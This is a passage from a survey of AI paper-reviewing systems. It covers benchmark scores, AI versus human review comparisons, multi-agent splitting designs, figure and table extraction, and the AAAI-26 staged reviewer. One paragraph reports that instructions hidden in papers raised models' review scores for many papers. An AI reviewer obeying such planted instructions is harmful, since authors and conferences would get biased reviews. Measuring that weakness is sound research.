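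| Reviewer and backbone model | Limit on criticisms | Average number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Kim's agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| Kim's agent, GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Kim's agent, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Kim's agent, GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
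| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | none | 11.1 | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9% |

Raising the limit from 5 points to 15 increased GPT-5.4's F1 by 17 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the best of the twelve models under the five-point limit. Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 22.6%, about half of Gemini 3.0 Pro's 44.1%.

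Kim and colleagues offer the agent to the public as CMU Paper Reviewer. Its best setting beats both services, but that comparison changes the backbone model as well as the design. When both use Claude Opus 4.7, their agent leads OpenAIReview by less than three points. Kim and colleagues also designed the benchmark, and they prompt their agent for the same qualities the benchmark measures, which gives it an advantage over services built for other purposes.

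The judge seems to rate criticisms much more favorably than the scientists did, and the gap varies by model. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the judge rated 88.9% fully positive on the benchmark. The share rose from 53.1% to 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 50.2% to 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used newly generated reviews and slightly fewer papers, but those differences are unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. A builder can use PeerReview Bench to compare versions of one reviewer, but shouldn't promise authors that 95% of its criticisms will be good.

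### A comparison with paid human reviewers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) tested a plainer baseline against unusually good human reviews. The reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Of the 74 authors who answered its survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

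King and Worthington took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers at its maximum reasoning setting. In the "matched" condition, the model received the manuscript, with its figures and tables, and rapidPeer's reviewer guidelines word for word, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for an AI reviewer and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. Under the guidelines, reviewers should give comprehensive, constructive suggestions and not focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The experiment therefore tests advice to authors and provides little evidence about scores or decisions.

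Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 judged the pairs, preferred the AI review in every one, and rated the AI reviews higher on average in all seven areas, including methods, theory and sources. Three former journal editors also ranked ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington add that the AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

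The unanimous verdict from GPT-5.5 is weak evidence by itself, because LLM judges can favour machine writing even when the judge and the writer come from different companies. The editors' verdict is more persuasive but covers only ten papers. If the AI review had won nine of ten independent pairs, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. The editors probably preferred the AI reviews, but the sample is too small to establish how large or general that preference is.

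Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges ranked the reviews without seeing the papers, so they may have rewarded form over sound judgement. This is a fair criticism of the overall ranking, because a judge who hasn't read a paper can't easily tell a true criticism from a plausible false one. However, King and Worthington separately checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. They also tested whether the judges preferred the AI's style, by rewriting the human reviews in that style, though Musgrave writes that they didn't. His complaint about the rubric is harder to answer, because a judge that rates seven areas rewards broad coverage, while a good human reviewer may spend two pages on the one problem that decides whether a paper is accepted.

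Other comparisons have given mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Faults to expect from the baseline

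A single-prompt reviewer often gives inflated scores, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did for rejected ICLR papers. Neither Kim and colleagues nor King and Worthington tested scores, so the quality of the criticisms in their studies doesn't show that a model's ratings are reliable. A builder who needs ratings should first check them on papers with known outcomes.

The baseline also overstates minor points, and prompting only partly fixes this. Kim and colleagues' prompt asked for significant issues only and discouraged criticism of limitations that the authors had already admitted, but the scientists still complained of excessive demands. CMU Paper Reviewer now weighs the severity of each criticism against the paper's stated limitations and lets authors argue back.

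Reviews also tend to run long, partly because builders ask for long comments. Kim's prompt required five to seven sentences of comment on every quotation, and 24 of the scientists' complaints were about vague or verbose reviews. Making more criticisms doesn't necessarily improve recall. OpenAIReview made more than twice as many per paper as Kim's agent did with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 15, but its recall was slightly lower.

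### What to record for a fair comparison

Small changes to a baseline can alter its results as much as a new architecture might, so a builder should record enough detail for someone else to rerun it.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the run | A newer model may beat an elaborate design built on an older one |
| Full prompt, and the papers used to adjust it | Adjusting a prompt on the test papers inflates its score |
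| Files supplied, and the model's context limit | A model can't find a flaw in an appendix it never received |
| Reasoning setting and temperature (how much the output varies between runs) | Both can affect how thorough and repeatable the reviews are |
| Tools, and any blocked websites | Web search can turn up the published paper or its reviews |
| Limit on the number of criticisms | It strongly affects recall, and so F1 |
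| Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), model calls, time and cost per paper | A larger design may win only because it does more work |
| Number of runs, and the spread of results | One run may be unusually good or bad |

The reported settings should be those the model actually received. Kim and colleagues passed the same settings to all three models, including a 200,000-token reasoning budget, but their software dropped any setting a provider didn't support. Claude received the budget, while GPT-5.2 received only a "high" reasoning setting.

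Comparisons should also hold the backbone model and the budget as constant as possible. Suppose a design with five agents uses 600,000 tokens per paper and finds 60% of planted errors, while a single prompt uses 60,000 tokens and finds 50%. The improvement may come from the extra agents or from the extra tokens. The builder should give the single model a similar budget, by raising its reasoning setting or letting it check more of its own claims, and put as much effort into its prompt as into the agents' prompts. If the new design uses search or code, the builder should also compare it with a single agent that has the same tools. The AAAI reviewer's planted-error benchmark and Havranek and Irsova's debate trial both include a single-pass version for comparison.

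## Splitting a long paper across several agents

Builders began dividing papers among agents because the models of 2023 often couldn't fit a whole paper in their context window, the number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its instructions and its own output. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) used a version of GPT-4 with a window of 8,192 tokens, while ICLR 2024 papers averaged about 9,800 tokens (*AutoRev*; Chitale, Shetye and colleagues, 2025). Splitting might also help when a paper does fit, because models can make poor use of material deep inside a long input, especially near the middle.

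### What longer windows have changed

The text of an ordinary paper no longer has to be split to fit in a model's context window. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *TreeReview* that some models could accept millions of tokens by 2025. Of the 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers that Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used in *ProReviewer*, 28% were longer than 26,000 tokens. A 26,000-token paper fills less than 3% of a million-token window.

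Papers can still be too long for smaller models. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, dropped every appendix because the extra text often caused errors. They also cut the end off any paper that was too long for a model to handle well. A reviewer run this way could not find the invented paper's flaw, which shows only in an appendix table.

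Some evidence suggests that recent models neglect parts of a long paper, but it is not strong. Fang and colleagues had LLM judges score reviews of papers of different lengths. Scores were 3% lower for the longest papers than for the shortest with TreeReview, which splits the paper, and 5.4% to 8.1% lower with other existing reviewers, most of which read the full text. The difference is small, and long papers may be harder to review for other reasons.

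*Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models from 2025 the harder task of answering 1,800 questions about errors in 715 papers. Many of the errors came from coordinated edits to several sections or pages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30.3 out of 100 when it read extracted text. Length probably explains only part of this result, because the score also penalises incomplete evidence and unrelated findings, and some of the errors would be hard to spot even in a short paper.

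### How MARG divides the work

MARG is a GPT-4-era system, so its scores are poor evidence about current models, but it shows clearly how agents can share a paper by exchanging messages. It works in five steps:

1. A program splits the paper at paragraph breaks into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, and labels each paragraph with its number and section.
2. Each chunk goes to a worker agent. A leader agent receives the task but none of the paper. An expert agent has no paper text either, only a prompt that tells it what to specialise in.
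3. The leader writes a plan and broadcasts questions. The other agents can reply only to the leader, so it has to pass on anything that one worker needs from another.
4. When the leader has no more questions, it writes its comments.
5. A fresh group without an expert examines each comment separately. Its leader asks whether the comment is clear, specific and valid, then rewrites, splits or deletes it.

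Three groups carry out steps 2 to 4 independently. In the experiments group, the expert designs the tests it would expect for the paper's claims, so that the leader can compare them with the tests the authors ran. The clarity expert keeps asking questions, and any whose answers aren't in the paper become comments. The impact expert is sceptical and asks why the work matters.

D'Arcy and colleagues tested MARG with nine researchers, who each uploaded a paper and rated the comments without knowing which system wrote them. MARG produced 3.7 good comments per paper, compared with 1.7 for a one-line prompt applied to each chunk and 0.3 for the GPT-4 prompt from Liang and colleagues' 2023 study. With so few participants, the lead over the one-line prompt could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The participants rated 71% of MARG's comments as specific, compared with 40% for Liang's prompt. But MARG made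 8.1 bad comments per paper, and six of the nine participants found its reviews "way too long".

MARG also used about 1.29 million tokens per paper, roughly 156 times as many as Liang's prompt, and took about an hour longer.

Messages between agents don't seem to explain the improvement on their own. In an automatic test on 30 papers, D'Arcy and colleagues gave nearly the same task prompt to a single agent that read the chunks separately and to a group that discussed them. The single agent matched 10.6% of the human reviewers' comments and the group matched 8.5%, although the group used more than twice as many tokens. The full system, which added expert agents and a refinement step, matched 15.8%.

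Agents can also lose information when they message each other. D'Arcy and colleagues read 30 of the main conversations and found a communication error in 70% of them. Often the leader sent the expert the placeholder "[insert summary here]" instead of a summary of the paper, though the expert usually noticed. In the refinement stage, the agents failed to delete an invalid comment in 47% of the conversations examined, sometimes after a worker had found the supposedly missing information.

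### A flaw in two distant places

Suppose a builder splits the invented 20-page paper into four chunks of five pages, one for each worker. On page 5, the paper claims that the new method beats the standard method "with the same training budget". The worker with pages 1 to 5 has no reason to doubt this. The worker with pages 16 to 20 sees that the new method was trained for 90 passes and the standard method for 30, but doesn't know that the paper claims equal budgets. It might call the comparison unfair, or it might assume that the main text explains the difference. If each worker only lists the problems in its own chunk, the contradiction may never reach the final review.

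Two rounds of questions would recover it. The leader first asks every worker to quote any comparison with another method, along with its conditions, and the first worker sends the claim from page 5. The leader then asks how many training passes each method received. The fourth worker replies with the two numbers from page 17, which show the leader that the claim is false. This depends on the leader asking about training passes. If it only asks whether the experiments look fair, all four workers may say yes. The fourth worker also has to send the numbers themselves, because the leader couldn't check the claim from a reply like "the appendix gives the training details".

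The table shows the estimated token use for this example, assuming 500 tokens of instructions per call, 200 for each message or worker's report, and 1,000 for the final review. A worker has to reread its chunk and its earlier messages every time it answers.

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Are the claim and the table together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-text pass | 1 | 16,500 | 1,000 | Yes |
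| Four separate chunks, then a merge | 5 | 19,300 | 1,800 | No |
| Four chunks and a leader, two rounds of questions | 11 | 43,700 | 3,000 | Only if the leader asks for both |
| Four agents that each read the full paper, then a merge | 5 | 67,300 | 1,800 | Yes, for every agent |

Two rounds of messages use about 2.7 times as many tokens as one full-text pass, to recover a connection that was already in the full-text model's context. That model can still miss the contradiction, but it doesn't depend on another agent to ask the right question.

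### TreeReview's questions and follow-ups

TreeReview replaces the open conversation with a tree of questions. One agent sees only the title, abstract and table of contents, and breaks the review into up to five broad questions. It divides each broad question into up to four narrower ones, and each of those into up to three.

A second agent answers the questions in the tree from the bottom up. For each of the narrowest questions, a small model ranks 1,024-token chunks of the paper by relevance, and the agent answers from the best three. It then combines these answers to address the broader question above them. If the answers aren't enough, it can add up to two follow-up questions, which it did for 39% of the questions that had sub-questions. At the top, the agent rereads the full paper along with the collected answers and writes the review.

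This design could catch the false claim about training budgets because its search picks chunks by relevance instead of position. A question about whether all methods received equal training might bring up both page 5 and page 17. But the agent that writes the initial questions might not ask it, since it hasn't read either page.

Chang and colleagues tested TreeReview with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 80 papers from ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023. They used the human reviewers' comments as the reference, so precision is the share of generated comments that a human reviewer also made.

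| Method, all with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Precision | Recall | Tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeReview | 32.1% | 21.7% | 459,000 |
| TreeReview without follow-ups | 26.1% | 19.6% | not reported |
| TreeReview without the tree (a direct prompt) | 13.5% | 15.8% | not reported |
| MARG | 13.4% | 24.0% | 2,314,000 |

TreeReview used 80% fewer tokens than MARG and had much higher precision, with slightly lower recall. Five experienced reviewers compared outputs for 20 papers. They preferred TreeReview's comments to MARG's 57.5% of the time, and its full reviews to those from a direct prompt with guidelines and examples 66% of the time. The tree clearly helped this older model, but the direct prompt used far less computation.

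### Reading less of the paper

AutoRev discards about half of a paper before reviewing it, which cuts the average input from 9,446 tokens to 4,147. It represents the paper as a graph of headings, passages and sentences, with links showing which parts contain others and which come next. To create training examples, Chitale and colleagues searched each paper for the passages most similar to sentences in its human reviews. They then trained a small neural network to predict those passages from the graph alone, so that it could work on papers without reviews. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote the review from the remaining text.

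AutoRev's reviews of 271 ICLR 2024 papers shared more words and phrases with the reference reviews than reviews from two earlier fine-tuned systems did. Chitale and colleagues report an average gain of 59% across their measures. But GPT-4 wrote the reference reviews by merging several human reviews, and a review can use similar wording without finding the same flaws. AutoRev's selection method also learns from what past reviewers discussed, so it may well discard an appendix table that reviewers rarely mention.

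Li and colleagues tried eight ways of retrieving passages in their error-finding test, and none gave a significant improvement. Retrieval works best when the reviewer already knows what to look for. To catch the false claim about training budgets this way, the reviewer would have to suspect the claim before fetching the table.

### Split and full-text reading on newer models

Three comparisons from 2026 use the same backbone model for split and full-text reading. OpenAIReview reads the paper one passage at a time, alongside the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. Another open-source reviewer, coarse, gives sections to parallel agents, adds an overview agent and filters the combined comments.

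| Test | Backbone model | Errors found with full-text reading | Errors found with split reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, planted errors | GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% (OpenAIReview) |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% (OpenAIReview) |
| Same | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% (OpenAIReview), 20.7% ('coarse) |
| Fang and colleagues, planted errors | Qwen3.5-397B | 21% (AI-Scientist-v2) | 19% (TreeReview) |
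| Jayaram and colleagues, real errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 89.7% (PAT) |

These results favour designs that check one part closely while keeping context from the wider paper. OpenAIReview's summary could carry the claim from page 5 forward to page 17 if it keeps the words about the training budget. Nguyen and colleagues found that coarse did worse than a single prompt with all four of the cheaper models they tried, although its filter may have removed some correct comments.

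In PAT, one agent first groups a paper's pages by theme and decides how much computation each group needs. The groups can overlap and combine distant pages, so one agent could be assigned pages 5 and 17. In a small test of 29 errors, PAT found 26 and a single model call found 16, but PAT used more computation. In one mathematics paper, the single call accepted a false claim that PAT disproved by constructing a counterexample. Shorter inputs can't explain PAT's advantage, because every agent receives the full paper, but dividing the work may help by leaving each agent more room to reason.

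OpenAIReview may also lead partly because it produces more comments. In Nguyen and colleagues' separate test on conference papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about 13 comments per paper with OpenAIReview and fewer than four with a single prompt. They also ran the models without reasoning mode, which probably hurt the single-prompt method most, because that method checks everything in one pass.

TreeReview's result suggests that review quality alone is not enough to judge these designs. With Qwen3.5-397B, its reviews scored an average of 0.55 out of 1 for quality, against 0.45 for the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, an automated research system. But TreeReview found no more of the planted errors than that reviewer did, and it used about 550,000 tokens per paper instead of 60,000.

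None of these tests changes only how the paper is divided while keeping the prompt and token budget equal, so a direct test of splitting on a current model is still missing. Such a test could plant contradictory statements at different distances from each other and give both designs the same budget. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) has a suitable kind of benchmark, with 130 contradictions for 26 papers. It also includes a useful check on the LLM judge, which is asked whether reviews of the unaltered papers detected the contradictions, when the right answer is always no.

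### Supplementary files and code

A paper's code and supplementary files can be many times longer than the paper, so they can overwhelm even a single agent with a large context window, as sometimes happened in Kim and colleagues' study.

A single agent can partly avoid this by keeping structured notes outside its working history. ProReviewer starts with the title and table of contents, then opens one section or table at a time. It labels claims "to be verified", "supported", "weak" or "invalid", and also records open questions. In the invented paper, the claim of equal budgets would stay marked "to be verified" until the agent found the training table. ProReviewer takes about 20 steps and 135,000 tokens per paper. When Fang and colleagues replaced its notes with free-form reasoning, its average score fell from 0.57 to 0.35.

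An agent can note a problem in a paper and still leave it out of the review. ProReviewer, with a trained 8B model, found 27% of the planted errors. In a sample of 50 altered conclusions that its reviews missed, the agent had recorded the inconsistency in its notes in 44% of cases. A leader that merges reports from several workers could easily make the same mistake.

For code, a sensible design would give one agent the paper and a list of its checkable claims, and have other agents search the files for evidence. Those agents should return the file name and the exact lines, because a summary such as "the training settings match the paper" can hide a discrepancy the reviewer needs to see. *PaperDoctor* similarly requires the model to quote the sentence at fault when it reports a writing problem. None of the split-reading comparisons above included code, so the main reason to divide code among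 agents is its length.

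## Reading figures, tables and equations

Agents can check only what survives the conversion from PDF, however a builder divides the paper. Extracting plain text often damages tables. An empty cell leaves no characters, so the numbers to its right can shift one column left. Bold type also disappears. In equations, 10⁻³ may come out as "10-3", which a model could read as a subtraction. Plots disappear, except for any axis labels stored as text.

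A model may then report the damage as an error in the paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in building SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in published papers. The team used optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text, and in pilot runs the models mistook garbled equations for errors in the paper. To repair the text, the team sent each page to GPT-4.1 with about eight images, showing the whole page and close-ups of its equations and paragraphs. They then checked every page by hand, which is feasible for 83 papers but not for a conference with 20,000.

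### Five input routes

The table estimates what a reviewer would read for a 20-page paper, assuming 800 tokens per page of text and 1,500 per page image.

| Input route | Input tokens | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 16,000 | Plots missing, columns shifted, superscripts flattened |
| OCR into markdown or LaTeX | 16,000, after a separate conversion of 20 page images | A plausible but wrong digit or symbol; plots usually missing |
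| Page images | 30,000 | Small print misread, values in plots only estimated |
| Original LaTeX source | Somewhat more than 16,000 | Plots usually missing, custom commands misunderstood |
| Text with page images | 46,000 | Two versions that disagree; images that distract the model |

Image costs depend on the provider and the resolution. A page at 250 dots per inch has three times as many pixels as the same page at 144, although some models shrink large images before reading them.

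According to its website, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Stanford Agentic Reviewer converts each PDF to markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, tables and bold type. Biswas and colleagues gave AAAI's reviewer both the markdown and the PDF, at a total cost of less than $1 per paper. Some survey respondents still complained about misread equations and tables.

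Reading the LaTeX source, the code from which many authors typeset their papers, avoids most conversion errors. *PaperMentor* (2026) describes a writing tutor for the online LaTeX editor Overleaf, in which one of twelve agents receives the code for the figures and tables. Working from source suits a tool for authors, but conferences usually collect only PDFs for review.

### A table whose "best" result isn't the best

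Suppose the invented paper on image classifiers reports these accuracies, with the caption "Best average in bold":

| Method | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 82.3 |
| Rival | 84.0 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| New | 83.1 | 80.9 | 88.9 | **84.3** |

Suppose a results table shows the new method's average, 84.3, in bold, although the rival method's average is higher, at 84.6. The extracted text might be "Rival 84.0 81.5 88.3 84.6 New 83.1 80.9 88.9 84.3", which keeps the numbers but loses the bold type. A reviewer given this text could catch the mistake only if the authors also claim in words that their method has the highest average.

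Markdown can preserve the bold type by putting asterisks around 84.3, which keeps the contradiction visible. But if the OCR model reads 84.3 as 84.8, the new method looks best and the error disappears. The LaTeX source has the exact digits and the command for bold type, though some authors define their own command for marking the best value, and the model then has to find the definition. A page image shows everything, but the model must read small type correctly and compare the rows. With both text and images, the model can take the digits from the text and the bold type from the image, but the prompt should specify which to trust when they disagree.

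A plot that contradicts its caption is harder to catch. Suppose the caption describes an error rate that falls as the training set grows, but the curve in the plot rises. Extracted text and markdown usually contain only the caption. LaTeX source usually adds only the name of an image file, although it contains the data if the authors drew the plot in LaTeX. The reviewer normally needs an image to see the curve.

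### Figures in ordinary reviews

Giving a model images doesn't reliably improve a general review. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 240 papers from 17 fields in AI, the natural sciences, engineering and the social sciences. Nearly half of the papers were about AI. The 13 tasks included summarising a paper, listing its weaknesses, scoring it, choosing the better of two papers, and resisting false statements or hidden instructions. Models that could process images did most tasks three times, once with text alone, once with text plus the extracted figures and tables, and once with page images. The table shows how often three commercial models chose the paper that had received the better decision.

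| Model (2025) | Text only | Text with figures and tables | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 69.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

The drops in the middle column may be chance, since each amounts to only two to four answers out of 96 questions. The weaknesses that Claude listed matched the human reviewers' about equally well with and without figures, and GPT-4o's matched slightly worse with figures. These tests measure agreement with human reviews and decisions, which seldom depend on a single wrong bar or arrow, so they are weak evidence on whether images help a model find such errors.

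Images helped most models resist hidden instructions to write a positive review. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B was given only the text, such an instruction raised its score for 78% of papers. Adding the figures reduced this share to 57%. But for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding them increased the share from 19% to 28%, although Gao and colleagues conclude that the protection holds regardless of model size.

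A separate agent could give the figures more attention. *Agent Reviewers* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines agents that specialise in different topics with a multimodal agent that comments on images and charts. A shared memory of information about earlier papers gives the agents background on each field. According to the lay summary, the agents read a paper, discuss it and write comments. The system outperformed existing AI reviewers on ICLR 2024 papers, and Lu and colleagues report that ablations supported every module and agent. This is some evidence for a dedicated visual agent, but a review can be better overall without identifying more errors in figures, and the shared memory may account for much of the system's lead.

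### SPOT's equation errors and duplicated images

SPOT tests error detection directly. Its 83 papers, published from 2024 onwards, contain 91 errors that their authors acknowledged, 32 of which led to retractions. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 are mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures. The other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental set-up.

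Son and colleagues ran ten models from early 2025 eight times on each paper. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The true precision may be slightly higher, because every reported problem that wasn't on the list counted as false. In the case studies, though, experts found only one unlisted problem that looked genuine.

The models differed in which kinds of errors they found. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%, but neither found any duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images and less than 5% of the equation errors. A builder who chose one of these models by its overall score would have missed nearly all errors of one kind.

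Figures could also distract a model from errors in the text. On 48 errors that were detectable without figures, GPT-4.1's recall was 8.4% with text alone and 0.5% when it also received the figures, but o3's recall rose from 25.7% to 34.6%. Like GPT-4.1, the two older open models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found fewer planted errors when they had the figures, and neither detected any reversed trends.

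Newer models are better at equations. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% on the 29 real errors, which were SPOT's equation and proof errors from mathematics and computer science. Jayaram and colleagues compare this with the 21.1% from 2025, but the older figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images that o3 never found, and comes from a stricter grader. The improvement on equations is therefore probably smaller than the gap between the two figures. Their test left out the image errors, so it gives no newer rate for those. *THEMIS* (2026), a benchmark of fraud in scientific papers, includes cases in which GPT-5 noticed a mismatch between text and image but marked the wrong place.

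### Contradictions between figures and text

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PRISMM-Bench* that human reviewers flagged at least one mismatch between a paper's parts in 17.0% of ICLR 2025 submissions. They collected 384 mismatches and asked models to choose the correct description of each from four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 63.8% when it saw only the conflicting parts, 58.1% with the full pages and 46.9% with the whole paper. The wording of the options can give the answer away. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.6% without seeing any of the paper, but only 34.0% after Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a uniform structured format.

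A multiple-choice question also reveals that something is wrong, a hint that a real reviewer doesn't get. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed this hint by having six models write ordinary reviews of 31 PRISMM-Bench papers from the page images. In one paper, the caption of a diagram assigns text to the third of three set-ups, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. Of the 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table and 3.3% identified the contradiction. The models mentioned a neighbouring figure without the flaw almost as often, so a mention is poor evidence that a model checked the figure.

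In a later run, Zhang and colleagues named the flawed figure in the prompt without saying it was flawed. The share of reviews that identified the contradiction rose from 4.3% to 20.4% overall. It rose from 16.1% to 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 9.7% to 35.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0% to 19.4% for GPT-5.4, with 31 reviews per model in each condition. The next table groups the papers by where the evidence for the contradiction was.

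| Evidence | Text only | Page images | Page images, figure named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the figure (20 papers) | 0% | 1.7% | 15.8% |
| Also in the text (11 papers) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

These rates are probably too high, because LLM judges decided whether a review had identified the contradiction. Two people checked a sample of the earlier reviews. Of those the judges had accepted, the two could decide on 19 and confirmed only 10. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, served only as judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would review papers.

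A general instruction to check for contradictions made no clear difference. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a prompt that stressed verification raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%, but the planted errors in that test included invalid statistical claims and wrong p-values, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also let each model list the figures and tables most central to the paper's claims and then check the top three. This used twice as many tokens but identified only 4.8% of the contradictions, partly because the flawed figure was among the three in 34% of runs.

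### Checks a builder can run

A PDF exported from LaTeX or Word usually stores its digits correctly even when their layout is lost. A program can therefore list all the numbers in a page's extracted text and check each number in the OCR version of the table against that list. In the example, an 84.8 that isn't on the list is probably a misreading, and a model can read that cell again from an enlarged image. This check won't catch two correct numbers that have swapped columns. To catch those, the builder can have a multimodal model copy the table from the page image, then compare that copy with the OCR version cell by cell. Scanned papers need the image comparison throughout, since their only text comes from OCR.

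Once the numbers have been read correctly, code can recompute the averages and test whether each bold value is the best in its column. The new method's three accuracies average 84.3, so only the bold-value test catches the mistake. If every value has one decimal place, rounding alone can make a printed average differ from the recomputed one by up to 0.1. The code must also account for whether higher or lower values are better and whether the average is weighted.

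Zhang and colleagues' results suggest making a separate model call for each figure and naming the figure in the prompt, although they did not test that design. The prompt could list the kinds of mismatch in *FMMD* (2026), a dataset of open peer reviews: conflicting values or trends, elements that appear only in the figure or only in the text, different sample sizes or conditions, and claims that the cited figure doesn't support. The model should quote the claim and identify the curve, bar or arrow that conflicts with it.

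This method will probably produce many objections. When Zhang and colleagues named the flawed figure, 82.3% of reviews raised some concern about it, four times the share that identified the known contradiction. A builder should run the same prompt on figures known to be sound, to see how often the model still raises objections. Presenting the same numbers once as a table and once as a chart is also worthwhile, because *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) warns that failures tied to one format may not be visible in a model's output.

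Token use is another limit. SPOT's papers contain 17.5 images on average, so sending the full text and all the page images with every call would use about 800,000 tokens per paper at the rates assumed above. Sending each figure with only the paragraphs that cite it would use far fewer tokens, but could leave out a claim that the figure contradicts.

Any criticism that depends on a symbol, exponent or unit should be checked before it reaches an author. A program can crop the expression from the page image and have a second model that hasn't seen the criticism transcribe it. If the transcription differs from the text the reviewer used, the system should drop the criticism or send it to a person. In one of SPOT's case studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to a surface area given in cm² per gram instead of m² per gram, a 10,000-fold difference. Son and colleagues suspect a real typo, but a converter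 that misread the unit would have led to the same objection.

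## Giving each review criterion its own stage

A builder can also divide a review by kind of problem. In each pass, the system reads the whole paper but looks for one kind of flaw, such as faulty proofs or missing comparisons, and a final pass merges the findings into one review. No single pass has to check everything, but the system has to read the paper many times, and the merging pass can drop something that an earlier pass found.

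Biswas and colleagues published the fullest account of this design in April 2026. It describes the system that reviewed papers for AAAI-26, the 2026 AAAI conference, during the first phase of reviewing in August and September 2025. The system's backbone model was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence of how the same design would perform with a current model.

### How the AAAI-26 system works

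The system first resamples each PDF so that its images have 250 dots per inch, because very detailed images could overflow the context window. Every later stage receives both this PDF and a markdown copy, with instructions on when to rely on which. Five stages follow in a fixed order:

1. **Story.** The model examines the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the main contribution, and asks whether the evidence supports them.
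2. **Presentation.** It assesses whether the paper is clear and well organised.
3. **Evaluations.** It inspects baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics, and can run Python code.
4. **Correctness.** It verifies equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python available.
5. **Significance.** It searches the web for closely related work and uses it to judge novelty and missing comparisons. The prompt tells it to ignore preprints.

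The stages resemble the instructions that AAAI gave its human reviewers, which group their questions under story, presentation, related work and evaluations.

Each stage also receives the prompts and results of the stages before it. In the invented paper on image classifiers, the story stage might note the claim of equal training budgets. The evaluations stage would then have that note when it reviewed the table that contradicts the claim. But a mistaken note would also be passed on, and could cause errors in every later stage.

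The system couldn't have caught this flaw if the authors had put the table in a separate supplement. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the system received only the paper's anonymous PDF.

After the five stages, another call compiles their findings into a draft with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references. A self-critique call then checks the draft against the paper and flags factual problems and unsupported claims, and a final call revises the review.

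Biswas and colleagues ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the outputs before processing the rest. A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked all the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, revealed author identities and missing sections, and people inspected every review it flagged. The model did not receive the papers, so it could not catch false criticisms. In a separate check of 1,356 citations from 100 reviews, Biswas and colleagues found one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

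The system finished all 22,977 reviews in less than 24 hours. The whole run cost less than $23,000, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

### Planting errors with SPECS

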